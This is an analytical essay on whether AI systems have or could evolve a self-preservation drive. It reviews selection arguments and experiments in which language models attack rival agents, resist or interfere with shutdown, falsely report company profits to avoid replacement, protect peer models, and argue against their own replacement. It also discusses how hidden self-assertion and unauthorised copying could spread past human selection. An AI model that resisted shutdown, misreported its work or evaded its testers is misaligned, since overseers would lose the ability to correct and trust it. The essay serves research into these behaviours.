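These proposals support Boudry's claim that intelligence doesn't make self-preservation inevitable. But they don't confirm Zador and LeCun's suggestion that self-preservation will be absent unless someone builds it in, because each proposal requires engineers to do something to prevent it.

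### How to tell it apart from an inherited motive

Self-protection that only serves a task should stop when survival no longer helps with it, while an inherited fear of ending should be less sensitive to such changes. This leads to different predictions:

| Situation | Survival as a means to the task | Inherited fear of ending |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | No resistance to shutdown | Resistance continues |
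| A successor will do the task equally well | Little or no resistance | Resistance continues |
| A successor will pursue a different goal | Resistance | Resistance, whatever the successor's goal |
| Being switched off helps the task | Cooperation | Reluctance |

In his debate with Russell, LeCun accepted that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee. But this holds only if the robot treats the task as finished. A robot that expects another order tomorrow still has a reason to keep running, and so does one that aims to check that it delivered the right drink.

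The value of protecting a robot also depends on how soon a successor can take over. If the owner replaces a wrecked robot by the next morning, each accident prevents only one delivery, so without protection the robots deliver nine coffees over ten days on average. Protecting the first robot would increase this to 9.5, which is still worthwhile but a much smaller benefit than before. If a second robot were following close behind with another cup, protection would be pointless. All this assumes that the goal is for someone to deliver the coffee. A successor would not help a robot whose goal is to deliver it personally.

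Sometimes the best way to complete a task is to stop existing. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. A discussion of Boudry's essay on the Human Progress newsletter uses the example of a missile, which has to stay intact until it gets close to its target and then explode. In a more ordinary case, a technician could make the coffee robot safe by switching it off for the first of its ten days. The robot could then expect to deliver nine coffees instead of 5.9, so it should allow the repair.

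An agent could value survival both in itself and as a means to other goals, as people do, so resisting shutdown during an unfinished task doesn't rule out an inherited survival motive. Resistance that continues after the task is finished, with no more work expected, would be more informative because the task can't explain it. Cooperation is harder to interpret, because evolved motives can give way to other goals, as when a parent risks their life for a child. A language model might also accept shutdown because helpful characters in its training text tend to do so. Researchers would therefore need to vary the task and the description of the shutdown separately to see which changes the agent's behaviour.

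## New selection acting on AI systems

A robot that protects itself only to finish a task should stop protecting itself once the task no longer requires it. Selection could produce self-protection that doesn't depend on any task. If some AI systems are harder to remove than others, and developers base new systems on the ones still in use, then the traits that make systems hard to remove will become more common, even if nobody wants them.

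Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, the three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. None requires genes or even living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. People abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

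AI models meet the three conditions too. Companies offer many different models, adapt new ones from old ones or reuse their designs and training data, and withdraw those that do badly. In this minimal sense, Zador and LeCun's premise that AI systems have not gone through natural selection is hard to maintain. But web browsers also meet the conditions, and they have not developed a fear of being uninstalled. Selection can produce a motive only if a system's behaviour affects whether it lasts and systems with the motive last longer.

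### Simulations in which motives evolved

Singh and colleagues found the best reward function for their simulated agents by testing thousands of candidates. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let a population of agents evolve its own reward function. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in and carnivores that attacked them. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was and stayed the same for life. The action network chose what to do and learned from changes in the score, so that when the score went up, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done. An agent born liking nearby plants would therefore learn to approach them, while one born disliking them would learn to walk away from its own food.

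Ackley and Littman didn't specify what the agents should like. An agent died if it ran out of energy or suffered too many attacks. An agent that stored enough energy could reproduce, passing on the networks it had inherited, with mutations, but not what it had learned. Populations with both evolution and learning tended to survive longer than those with only one. In one long-lived population, selection at first preserved the liking for plants. Later agents inherited a tendency to approach plants, so the liking mattered less to survival and mutations could alter it with little harm.

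In 2001 a Russian group tested whether evolution would make behaviour depend on an internal need. In the simulation by Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, agents lived in a row of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent could see only its own cell and the two beside it. It could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and it died when its energy R reached zero. Its neural network received two signals about its own condition:

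motivation to find food = (R₀ − R) / R₀, but never below 0

motivation to mate = R / R₁, but never above 1

R₀ is an ideal energy level, and R₁ is half of it. When energy is at 20% of the ideal level, the food signal is 0.8 and the mating signal is 0.4. At 60%, the food signal is 0.4 and the mating signal is at its maximum of 1.

All 200 agents in the starting population had the same instincts, which made them eat any grass they saw, try to mate with any neighbour, and jump away when they had neighbours on both sides. The connections from the two motivation signals started at zero, so at first an agent's energy did not affect what it did. Mutation could change this in one population, but the researchers kept the signals switched off in a comparison population.

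| Chance of grass appearing in a cell at each step | With motivation signals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, with more agents | Survived |

When agents could use the signals, they evolved to stop mating if they were short of energy and to mainly mate if they had plenty. Stopping saved a lot of energy, since an attempt to mate used five times as much as a step to the next cell. This behaviour is a drive in the strict sense, unlike the food-seeking that evolved in Shkolnikov's simulated dish, because the agents responded differently to the same neighbour depending on their internal state.

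Both simulations had a lot built in. Ackley and Littman supplied the learning rule, the senses, and a body that needed food, and let the agents' likes evolve. Burtsev and colleagues also supplied the starting instincts and the formulas for hunger and readiness to mate, so the agents only had to evolve a use for them. The agents in both simulations evolved appetites that kept them alive, though they had no concept of death.

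### Why competition might favour selfish systems

People choose which AI systems to keep, whereas nobody chose among the agents in those simulated worlds. Hendrycks thinks this difference will matter less than one might expect, because the people choosing will be under competitive pressure themselves. In his scenario, which he calls speculative, companies hand over more and more decisions to AI agents because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. Governments and their armed forces do the same because of national rivalry. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second agent does better, and other companies copy it. If AI systems start to design their own successors, many generations of AI could pass before people notice a change.

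Self-preservation could spread in the same way without any reasoning by the AI. Hendrycks argues that a company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one so entangled in its daily work that switching it off causes trouble. A chatbot that begs people not to turn it off might also last longer, whether or not it feels anything.

Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, but he uses the word for any behaviour that spreads a system's information at the expense of others. His definition covers software that puts people out of work without representing what a human is. Much of this selfishness therefore involves no motive. Selfishness in this sense also doesn't always favour self-preservation, as Hendrycks acknowledges. An agent may spread more of its information by giving resources to similar agents or sacrificing itself for them, as a honeybee does. Selection could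 equally favour a model that readily lets a successor based on it take its place.

### A worked example

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that shows how selection changes the average of any trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, and z̄ is the population average. An individual has w copies in the next round, and the average is w̄. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies, and E means the average over the population. This term is zero when copying is exact.

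Suppose half of the running copies of an AI system are compliant (z = 0) and half are self-assertive (z = 1), meaning that they resist being replaced. For every compliant copy in use now, users will have 1.2 in the next round. For every self-assertive copy, they will have 0.8. Then:

w̄ = 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

Cov(w, z) = (average of w × z) − w̄ × z̄ = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

The trait's average falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In a population of 100, the number of self-assertive copies falls from 50 to 40, and the number of compliant copies rises from 50 to 60.

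The average can rise only if self-assertive copies multiply faster than compliant ones or something turns compliant copies into self-assertive ones. Each case in the table starts with equal numbers of the two.

| Situation | Compliant rate | Self-assertive rate | Average after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users prefer compliant copies | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Users can't tell the two kinds apart | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
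| Self-assertive copies also copy themselves without permission | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| Retraining makes a quarter of the compliant copies self-assertive | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Hiding self-assertion stops users from selecting against it, but is not enough to make it spread. Unauthorised copying can make it spread even though users still prefer the compliant kind. In this example, each self-assertive copy would have to add more than 0.4 unauthorised copies per round, and the table uses 0.6. At the rates in the table, the self-assertive kind would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 30 rounds.

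Retraining works differently because users keep choosing compliant copies, but the process that makes new copies undoes the effect of that choice. This might happen if developers trained each new version to persist with longer tasks. The average would rise if retraining changed more than a sixth of the compliant copies.

The equation is an accounting method and can't predict the rates. The rates depend on who decides which systems to copy and what they can observe, and Hendrycks and his critics disagree mainly about these two factors.

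### Breeding or natural selection?

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) is the fullest reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, since dog breeding meets them too. Hendrycks, they say, starts from this broad definition of natural selection but predicts selfishness, which follows only when no one directs the selection.

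Their argument uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Populations differ, for example, in how accurately they copy, in whether small changes have small effects on success, and in how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. For AI, Boudry and Friederich emphasise three differences from a typical animal population:

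| | Typical animal population | AI systems under human control |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected mutations | Often large changes that engineers choose |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Selection | Nobody plans it | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

The first two differences don't settle much by themselves. Bacteria, for example, also pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the third, since people who choose which variants to keep can determine the result even if the variants arise at random.

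Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication. An animal population is domesticated, in their sense, to the extent that people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Developers can likewise discard AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, because people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select its AI systems for how well they kill.

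Hendrycks partly anticipated this reply. He argues that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is of little use here, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. On his view, nearly all commercial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition rewards whatever customers, courts and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has become safer too. They admit AI differs from both because it can go wrong in many more ways and engineers understand it less well. But breeders selected traits deliberately for millennia without understanding genes, despite occasional nasty surprises such as poisonous potatoes.

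This shows that competition doesn't have to erode safety, but the comparison with airlines seems weaker for the behaviour Hendrycks worries about. A crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas a company might profit from an agent that quietly misleads its competitors or a regulator. Buyers would then have little reason to select against the behaviour, and might not know about it.

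### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known domestication experiment is a useful test of the comparison. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia with Lyudmila Trut, who later took over the work. They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test as the pup grew. Typically, no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females were bred.

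The tamest foxes, which the researchers called the elite, sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By 1999, after more than 30 generations and some 45,000 foxes, the figure was 70 to 80%. The institute bred a separate line from the most hostile foxes, and their descendants became more aggressive.

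The experiment also became famous because some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these. Many biologists concluded that breeding for tameness alone produces the typical look of domestic animals. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in 2020. They traced the foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 19th century, and showed that some of those animals were already tame and spotted. So Belyaev did not start with wild foxes, and his experiment is poor evidence that selection for tameness causes floppy ears and white patches.

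The criticism does not overturn the main behavioural result, that the foxes became tamer over the generations. It may help explain why they changed so quickly, because the starting population already included some unusually tame animals. Boudry suggests in *What Does AI Want?* that selection in the wild could give AI systems drives of their own after millions of rounds. Building a drive from nothing might take that long, but if some systems had already picked up self-protective behaviour from human text or long tasks, selection would only have to make those systems more common.

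Belyaev and Trut bred foxes that were less afraid of people, but the foxes still ate when they were hungry and avoided pain. Domestication shows that people can breed a docile animal, but it doesn't show that docility removes self-preservation.

Unlike a fox being bred for friendliness, an AI system might work out that it is being tested and pretend to be friendly until it has been selected. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system aware of how people select would try to avoid being weeded out, but they call this objection circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness. But selfishness could come from elsewhere and survive because the people selecting can't see it, as when users can't tell self-assertive copies from compliant ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that deception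 of this kind could be catastrophic and deny only that it would be Darwinian.

### The conditions under which they agree

Boudry and Friederich concede Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and start choosing their own mates. The systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, differ in ways that their copies inherit, and compete for computing time or money over many generations. The most persistent would leave the most copies, and they might well resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich think this could happen by accident or because somebody deliberately set up such a contest.

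Selection requires variation among copies. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce but don't evolve, because their copies are all the same.

AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily evolve by blind selection either. A very intelligent system that designed its successors would choose their traits in advance, as an engineer does. Such a system might be extremely dangerous, but its successors would have the motivations it chose for them.

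### Selection for pleasing people

If people keep control, the more likely fault may be flattery. Heylighen argues that users' demands are the selective pressure on AI systems, so systems that satisfy their users spread. He sees this as the opposite of selection for dominance, and expects it to make AI submissive and sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. He cites cases of people who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged their beliefs.

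Hendrycks expects flattery too. He observes that an AI system can spread by appearing useful even when it isn't, and that people who rate answers sometimes reward a false statement because they believe it themselves. The two disagree, however, about whether flattery excludes selfishness in Hendrycks's sense.

Selection among AI systems probably doesn't have to favour a fear of ending, because pleasing people can also help a system last. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested at losing a model they found warmer, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o's manner made people attached to it, and their attachment kept it in use for longer, whether or not GPT-4o wanted this. This is the kind of differential success that Lewontin's conditions describe, and it favoured an agreeable manner rather than a fear of ending.

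### Can today's systems start to evolve?

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry notes that this is nearly the same as the distinction he and Friederich draw between domestic and feral systems, but he thinks Müller, Szathmáry and Steels exaggerate how close the danger is.

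In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even a breeder can fail. People won't understand the inner workings of complex AI systems, so they will have to judge the systems by how they behave, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic fault. For example, a system that does something disastrous once in a million tasks has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without showing the fault. If it is also slightly more useful than its rivals, its developers will choose it.

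Boudry correctly responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, and he accepts that this carries some risk. But a dog with a rare fault harms only the people near it, while developers can run a faulty model in millions of places at once.

Müller and colleagues also cite recent work in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. They argue only that this could allow evolution to begin. Copying would still have to introduce differences that later copies inherit, and some variants would have to outlast others without people deciding which. But replication takes control of reproduction away from the breeder, so it is the step that matters most in Boudry's own argument.

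Boudry's main objection is that once a language model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. By contrast, when a moth's wings mislead a bird, the genes for those wings become more common. His claim seems too strong. Developers decide which models to keep and build on partly by how they behave in tests and how much people like them, so a model that misleads its testers could influence later models. This influence is indirect, and developers can interrupt it when they notice the deception.

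Researchers would need records of successive versions of a system to find out whether selection was producing a motive. If selection were producing it, the motive should become more common over the generations and help the versions that have it last longer. It should also stop spreading if people took back control of the copying. In a related proposal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system can evolve enough to require controls.

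Boudry already agrees with Müller and colleagues that governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, because evolving replicators are very hard to eradicate. Smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated.

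## Tests of self-preservation in language models

The evolved motive that people most often claim to find in today's language models is the wish to stay alive. Researchers have looked for it in simulated worlds, in invented workplace dilemmas, and in tests where a model learns that someone is about to switch it off. Some models do act to keep themselves running, and there are at least four possible reasons:

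- **A learned human motive.** The model picked up the wish to survive from human writing and now acts on it.
- **Instrumental reasoning.** The model works out that it has to keep running to achieve something else.
- **A habit of finishing tasks.** Training rewarded the model for completing tasks, so it carries on without considering its survival at all.
- **Role-play.** The prompt reads like a story in which a character would fight for its life, and the model continues the story.

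Only a learned human motive would be a carry-over, since a role lasts no longer than the scene.

### A simulated world with no stated goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each agent uses one unit of energy per step if it stays still and two if it moves. It gains 50 units when it reaches a food source and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

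The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. The agents looked for food anyway and made more long journeys than agents moving at random. In a version with plenty of food, which the researchers ran only with GPT-4o-mini, the agents reproduced so often that the population grew exponentially.

Two further experiments forced a choice. In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In the treasure test, the prompt told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or crossed a patch of poison, and the prompt warned that agents would die soon after stepping on the poison.

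GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of the scarcity trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling it it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7%. The Claude models never attacked. In the treasure test, adding poison reduced obedience from 100% to 33.3% in three models, but three others walked into the poison every time.

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages rather than trial counts, but the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. Their other figures confirm this. In the game version, GPT-4.1-mini shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with an average of 2.83 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 shares and five with none would give those numbers. The table converts the percentages into trials out of six.

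| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") | Obeyed (safe path) | Obeyed (poison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
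| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With so few trials, the results for any one model are very uncertain. If calling the world a game made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap as large as five attacks against one would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. A fall from six to two in the treasure test would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Six trials without an attack also don't show that a model is peaceful, since a model that attacks 39% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no attacks in six trials. The two Claude models made no attacks in a combined 24 trials, which is better evidence but still compatible with an attack rate of around 10%.

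The treasure results give stronger evidence when combined. Across all eight models, agents obeyed in 45 of 48 trials when the path was safe and in 31 of 48 when it had poison. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand experiments, so the warning of death probably changed how some models behaved.

### Did these models learn to survive from text?

Masumori and Ikegami think language models inherit survival motivations from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because all eight models learned from human text. Exposure to human writing also can't by itself explain why the models behaved so differently from one another. GPT-4o usually killed its neighbour, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its neighbour energy.

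The claim that every model showed survival-oriented behaviour is also weaker than it sounds. Masumori and Ikegami count self-protection, reproduction and giving up energy for others as survival-oriented, and few sensible actions in this world would not qualify.

Role-play seems at least as good an explanation of the attacks. The prompt set no survival goal, but it told agents that they could "attack and kill" others, listed their descendants and the number of steps they had survived, and asked for their thoughts and feelings. One agent's response, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," resembles a line from a science-fiction film. Milder wording than "attack and kill" gave similar results in preliminary tests, so that phrase alone doesn't explain the attacks.

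Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression outside the game version reflects a genuine survival instinct, and that it attacked less in the game version because nothing is at stake in a game. But its behavior would also be expected to change if it were role-playing, because the added sentence changes the scene.

Instrumental reasoning doesn't explain the attacks well, because the agents in the scarcity test had no task to survive for. It may explain some of the refusals to cross the poison. The warning didn't make clear whether an agent would live long enough to reach the treasure, and an agent that expected to die on the way had no reason to set out. A habit of finishing tasks would make an agent more likely to cross, and may be why GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always tried to.

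### Public thoughts and secret ones

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems for self-preservation with 1,000 invented dilemmas. Each dilemma gives the system a role, such as managing medical supplies, and a threat, such as a superior competitor. The system then chooses between a lawful action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running. They measured self-preservation as the percentage of harmful choices.

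The researchers asked each of 20 models to choose twice, once in "superficial thoughts" for users to see and once in "inner thoughts" that nobody else would know. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice 0.9% of the time in its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of the time in its inner thoughts. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed below 3% in both but refused to answer about a third of the questions.

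Lu and colleagues conclude that many models conceal a readiness to do harm in order to survive. But asking a model for both secret and public thoughts comes close to asking it to play a deceptive character. One version of Qwen3 chose harm in 25.3% of its public thoughts and only 1.3% of its secret ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were hiding a wish to survive. When the researchers asked for just one choice, Llama 3.1-8B chose harm in 4.1% of cases, compared with 45.9% in its secret thoughts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

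In a separate test, four models kept a company's accounts for five simulated years. The researchers told the models that the board would replace them if the company made consecutive losses. All four reported accurately in the first two years, when the company made a profit. The company then lost money for three years. In the final year, three of the models falsely reported a profit in four out of five runs.

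The models' instructions also included a "secret" that nobody would monitor what they did with the raw data, another strong cue for a story about deception. The comparison between good and bad years doesn't isolate survival as a motive, because the models might have been trying to please the board. A better control would be a loss-making company whose accounting system isn't at risk of being replaced.

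### Strengthening self-preservation inside a model

Lu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three small models. Part of a model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. The researchers had each model answer questions under instructions to value its own survival, and again under instructions to do the opposite. They compared the activity in the two cases to find a direction in this space, v, associated with self-preservation.

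The models' activity tended to lie further along this direction when they made harmful choices. To find out whether the direction also affected the choices, the researchers changed the activity h as the model wrote its answer:

h → h + c × v

A positive c strengthens the self-preservation pattern and a negative c weakens it. The table shows the percentage of harmful choices.

| Model | c = −4 | c = −2 | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
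|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 9.0% |

The effect is large in Qwen3-8B and small in the other two models. At c = 4, Qwen3-8B also repeated itself endlessly in more than 60% of its answers, so we can infer little from its result at that setting. Still, the results resemble those of Anthropic's experiment on desperation.

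The experiment doesn't show where this pattern came from or whether it is more than a role. Lu and colleagues found the direction by telling models to act as if they valued their survival, so strengthening it may just make a model play that character more fully.

Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. Qwen3-8B chose harm in 8.2% of cases normally and in 46.4% when a note said that fulfilling its mission mattered most. Notes about its value to society or about long-term benefits raised the figure only to 14.6% and 17.5%. The mission note also had the largest effect in the other two models. Instrumental reasoning or a habit of finishing tasks would produce this pattern. However, the note also said that shutdown would leave the model an "inactive, useless entity", and this added drama may explain part of the effect.

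### Switching a model off before it has finished

Some of the most widely repeated evidence of a survival instinct comes from tests in which a model learns that people plan to replace it. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a test in which the chatbot took steps to avoid being replaced, and concluded that such systems want to survive as people do. The Quanta Magazine essay compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". On this reading, the chatbot tried to avoid being shut down only because of these instructions. Hinton said he had based his remarks on a document from Anthropic.

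Mitchell thinks people see a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. People don't worry, for example, that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will resist being switched off before it finishes a video.

The criticism is convincing for tests in which a model is told to pursue a goal whatever happens, but later researchers used more ordinary tasks. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models were given simple tasks. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with being switched off so that they could finish. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

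In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported a different result from a similar set-up, in which the task was a series of maths problems. The researchers reworded the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. They still complied when the instructions added that a newer model would replace them.

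The wording of the instructions explains at least part of the disagreement. The Google DeepMind team tried instructions that Schlatter's organisation, Palisade Research, had written to be clearer, and found them less effective than the team's own. According to Digi24, Marshall considers it an open question why some resistance persists. Palisade's researchers have called the lack of robust explanations for such behaviour "not ideal", Ben Turner reported for Live Science in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

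The DeepMind team also requested the shutdown after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. This is probably the best evidence against a learned fear of being shut down, because such a fear shouldn't disappear once the maths is done. The researchers accept that the models might still have a mild preference for survival, too weak to measure in this test.

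Instrumental reasoning and a habit of finishing tasks are harder to tell apart, because both predict that resistance will stop when the task does. When Gemini didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or save its progress. That suggests instrumental reasoning, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acts.

Role-play may also have contributed. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The proportion rose to 89% when the researchers had told it in advance to expect and obey the message. A model that thinks it has to solve a puzzle might interfere with the shutdown without wanting to survive or caring much about the maths.

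Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about how reassuring the result is. One argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already doing the kind of reasoning that worries safety researchers. Clear instructions can override that reasoning in one situation, but developers can't write them for every situation. A reply distinguished between recognizing that a particular shutdown would interfere with a particular task and having a general tendency to avoid shutdown. The experiment gives evidence only of the first.

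### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, protected another model in some trials. The researchers hadn't told them to do so and had only described each model's past interactions with the other. A fear of its own ending can't explain why a model would protect a different one.

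Models protected another model more often when it had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions, but they also protected models that had been uncooperative. They also protected themselves more when another model was present.

A habit of finishing tasks doesn't fit this finding, because the models acted against the goal users had given them. Instrumental reasoning would fit only if a model predicted that the other model would be useful later. A human motive learned from text, such as loyalty to those who have cooperated, seems a more promising explanation here than in the shutdown tests.

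The main alternative to loyalty as an explanation is role-play. Stories that establish a friendship between two characters and then threaten one of them usually lead to a rescue, and the models may be following that pattern. The researchers could test this by including the same history among many irrelevant details, or by describing ordinary software that had been cooperative instead of a model. If the models protected a spreadsheet program just as often, loyalty to a fellow AI would be a poor explanation.

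### Would a model accept a better replacement?

If a model values its survival only because it wants a job done, it should step aside for a system that does the job better. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran an approximate test of this on 23 models. They gave each model test scores for two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it. The model had to recommend one of them, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of the candidate.

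A model that considered only the scores would give the same answer in both roles. The researchers measured how often each model instead recommended keeping the old system when playing the old system and installing the new one when playing the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the role of the old system, models often invented drawbacks of switching, which they dismissed as minor in the role of the new system.

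These results count against instrumental reasoning about the job, since the candidate was always better on average and the models had no unfinished task. The remaining explanations are a learned motive and role-play. The test can't easily distinguish them, because a model that argues for whichever side it is given, as a lawyer does, would get a high score without any fear for its own survival.

Migliarini and colleagues included a control in which the model judged the two systems as an outsider. Its recommendations as the new system mostly agreed with the outsider's, while its recommendations as the old system often didn't, especially in the models with the highest rates. So the distortion came mainly from the role facing replacement. But the new system was better, so arguing for it required less distortion. Another useful control would be to have the model play a sales representative for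 the old product and then for the new one. If its recommendations changed just as often, concern for survival would explain little of the effect.

The researchers also varied the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. Describing the replacement as a further-trained version of the old system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% in the ordinary version, and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the reasoning version. Calling it a competitor's system seemed to raise both rates slightly. People might likewise prefer to hand a business to a relative rather than a rival, but a model playing the role of a loyal company system would show the same pattern.

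Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score of 3.5% may partly reflect a trained habit of deferring rather than good judgement. In a further test, which used the models' own names and real published scores, it agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower published scores.

### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change will reduce a model's resistance to being switched off:

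| Change | Learned human motive | Instrumental reasoning | Habit of finishing tasks | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Continues | Stops | Stops | Depends on the scene |
| An equally good system will finish the task | Continues | Stops | Continues | Depends on the scene |
| Dry technical wording | Continues | Continues | Continues | Falls |
| Less training on completing tasks | Continues | Continues | Falls | Continues |
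| No human writing about the fear of death | Falls | Continues | Continues | May fall |

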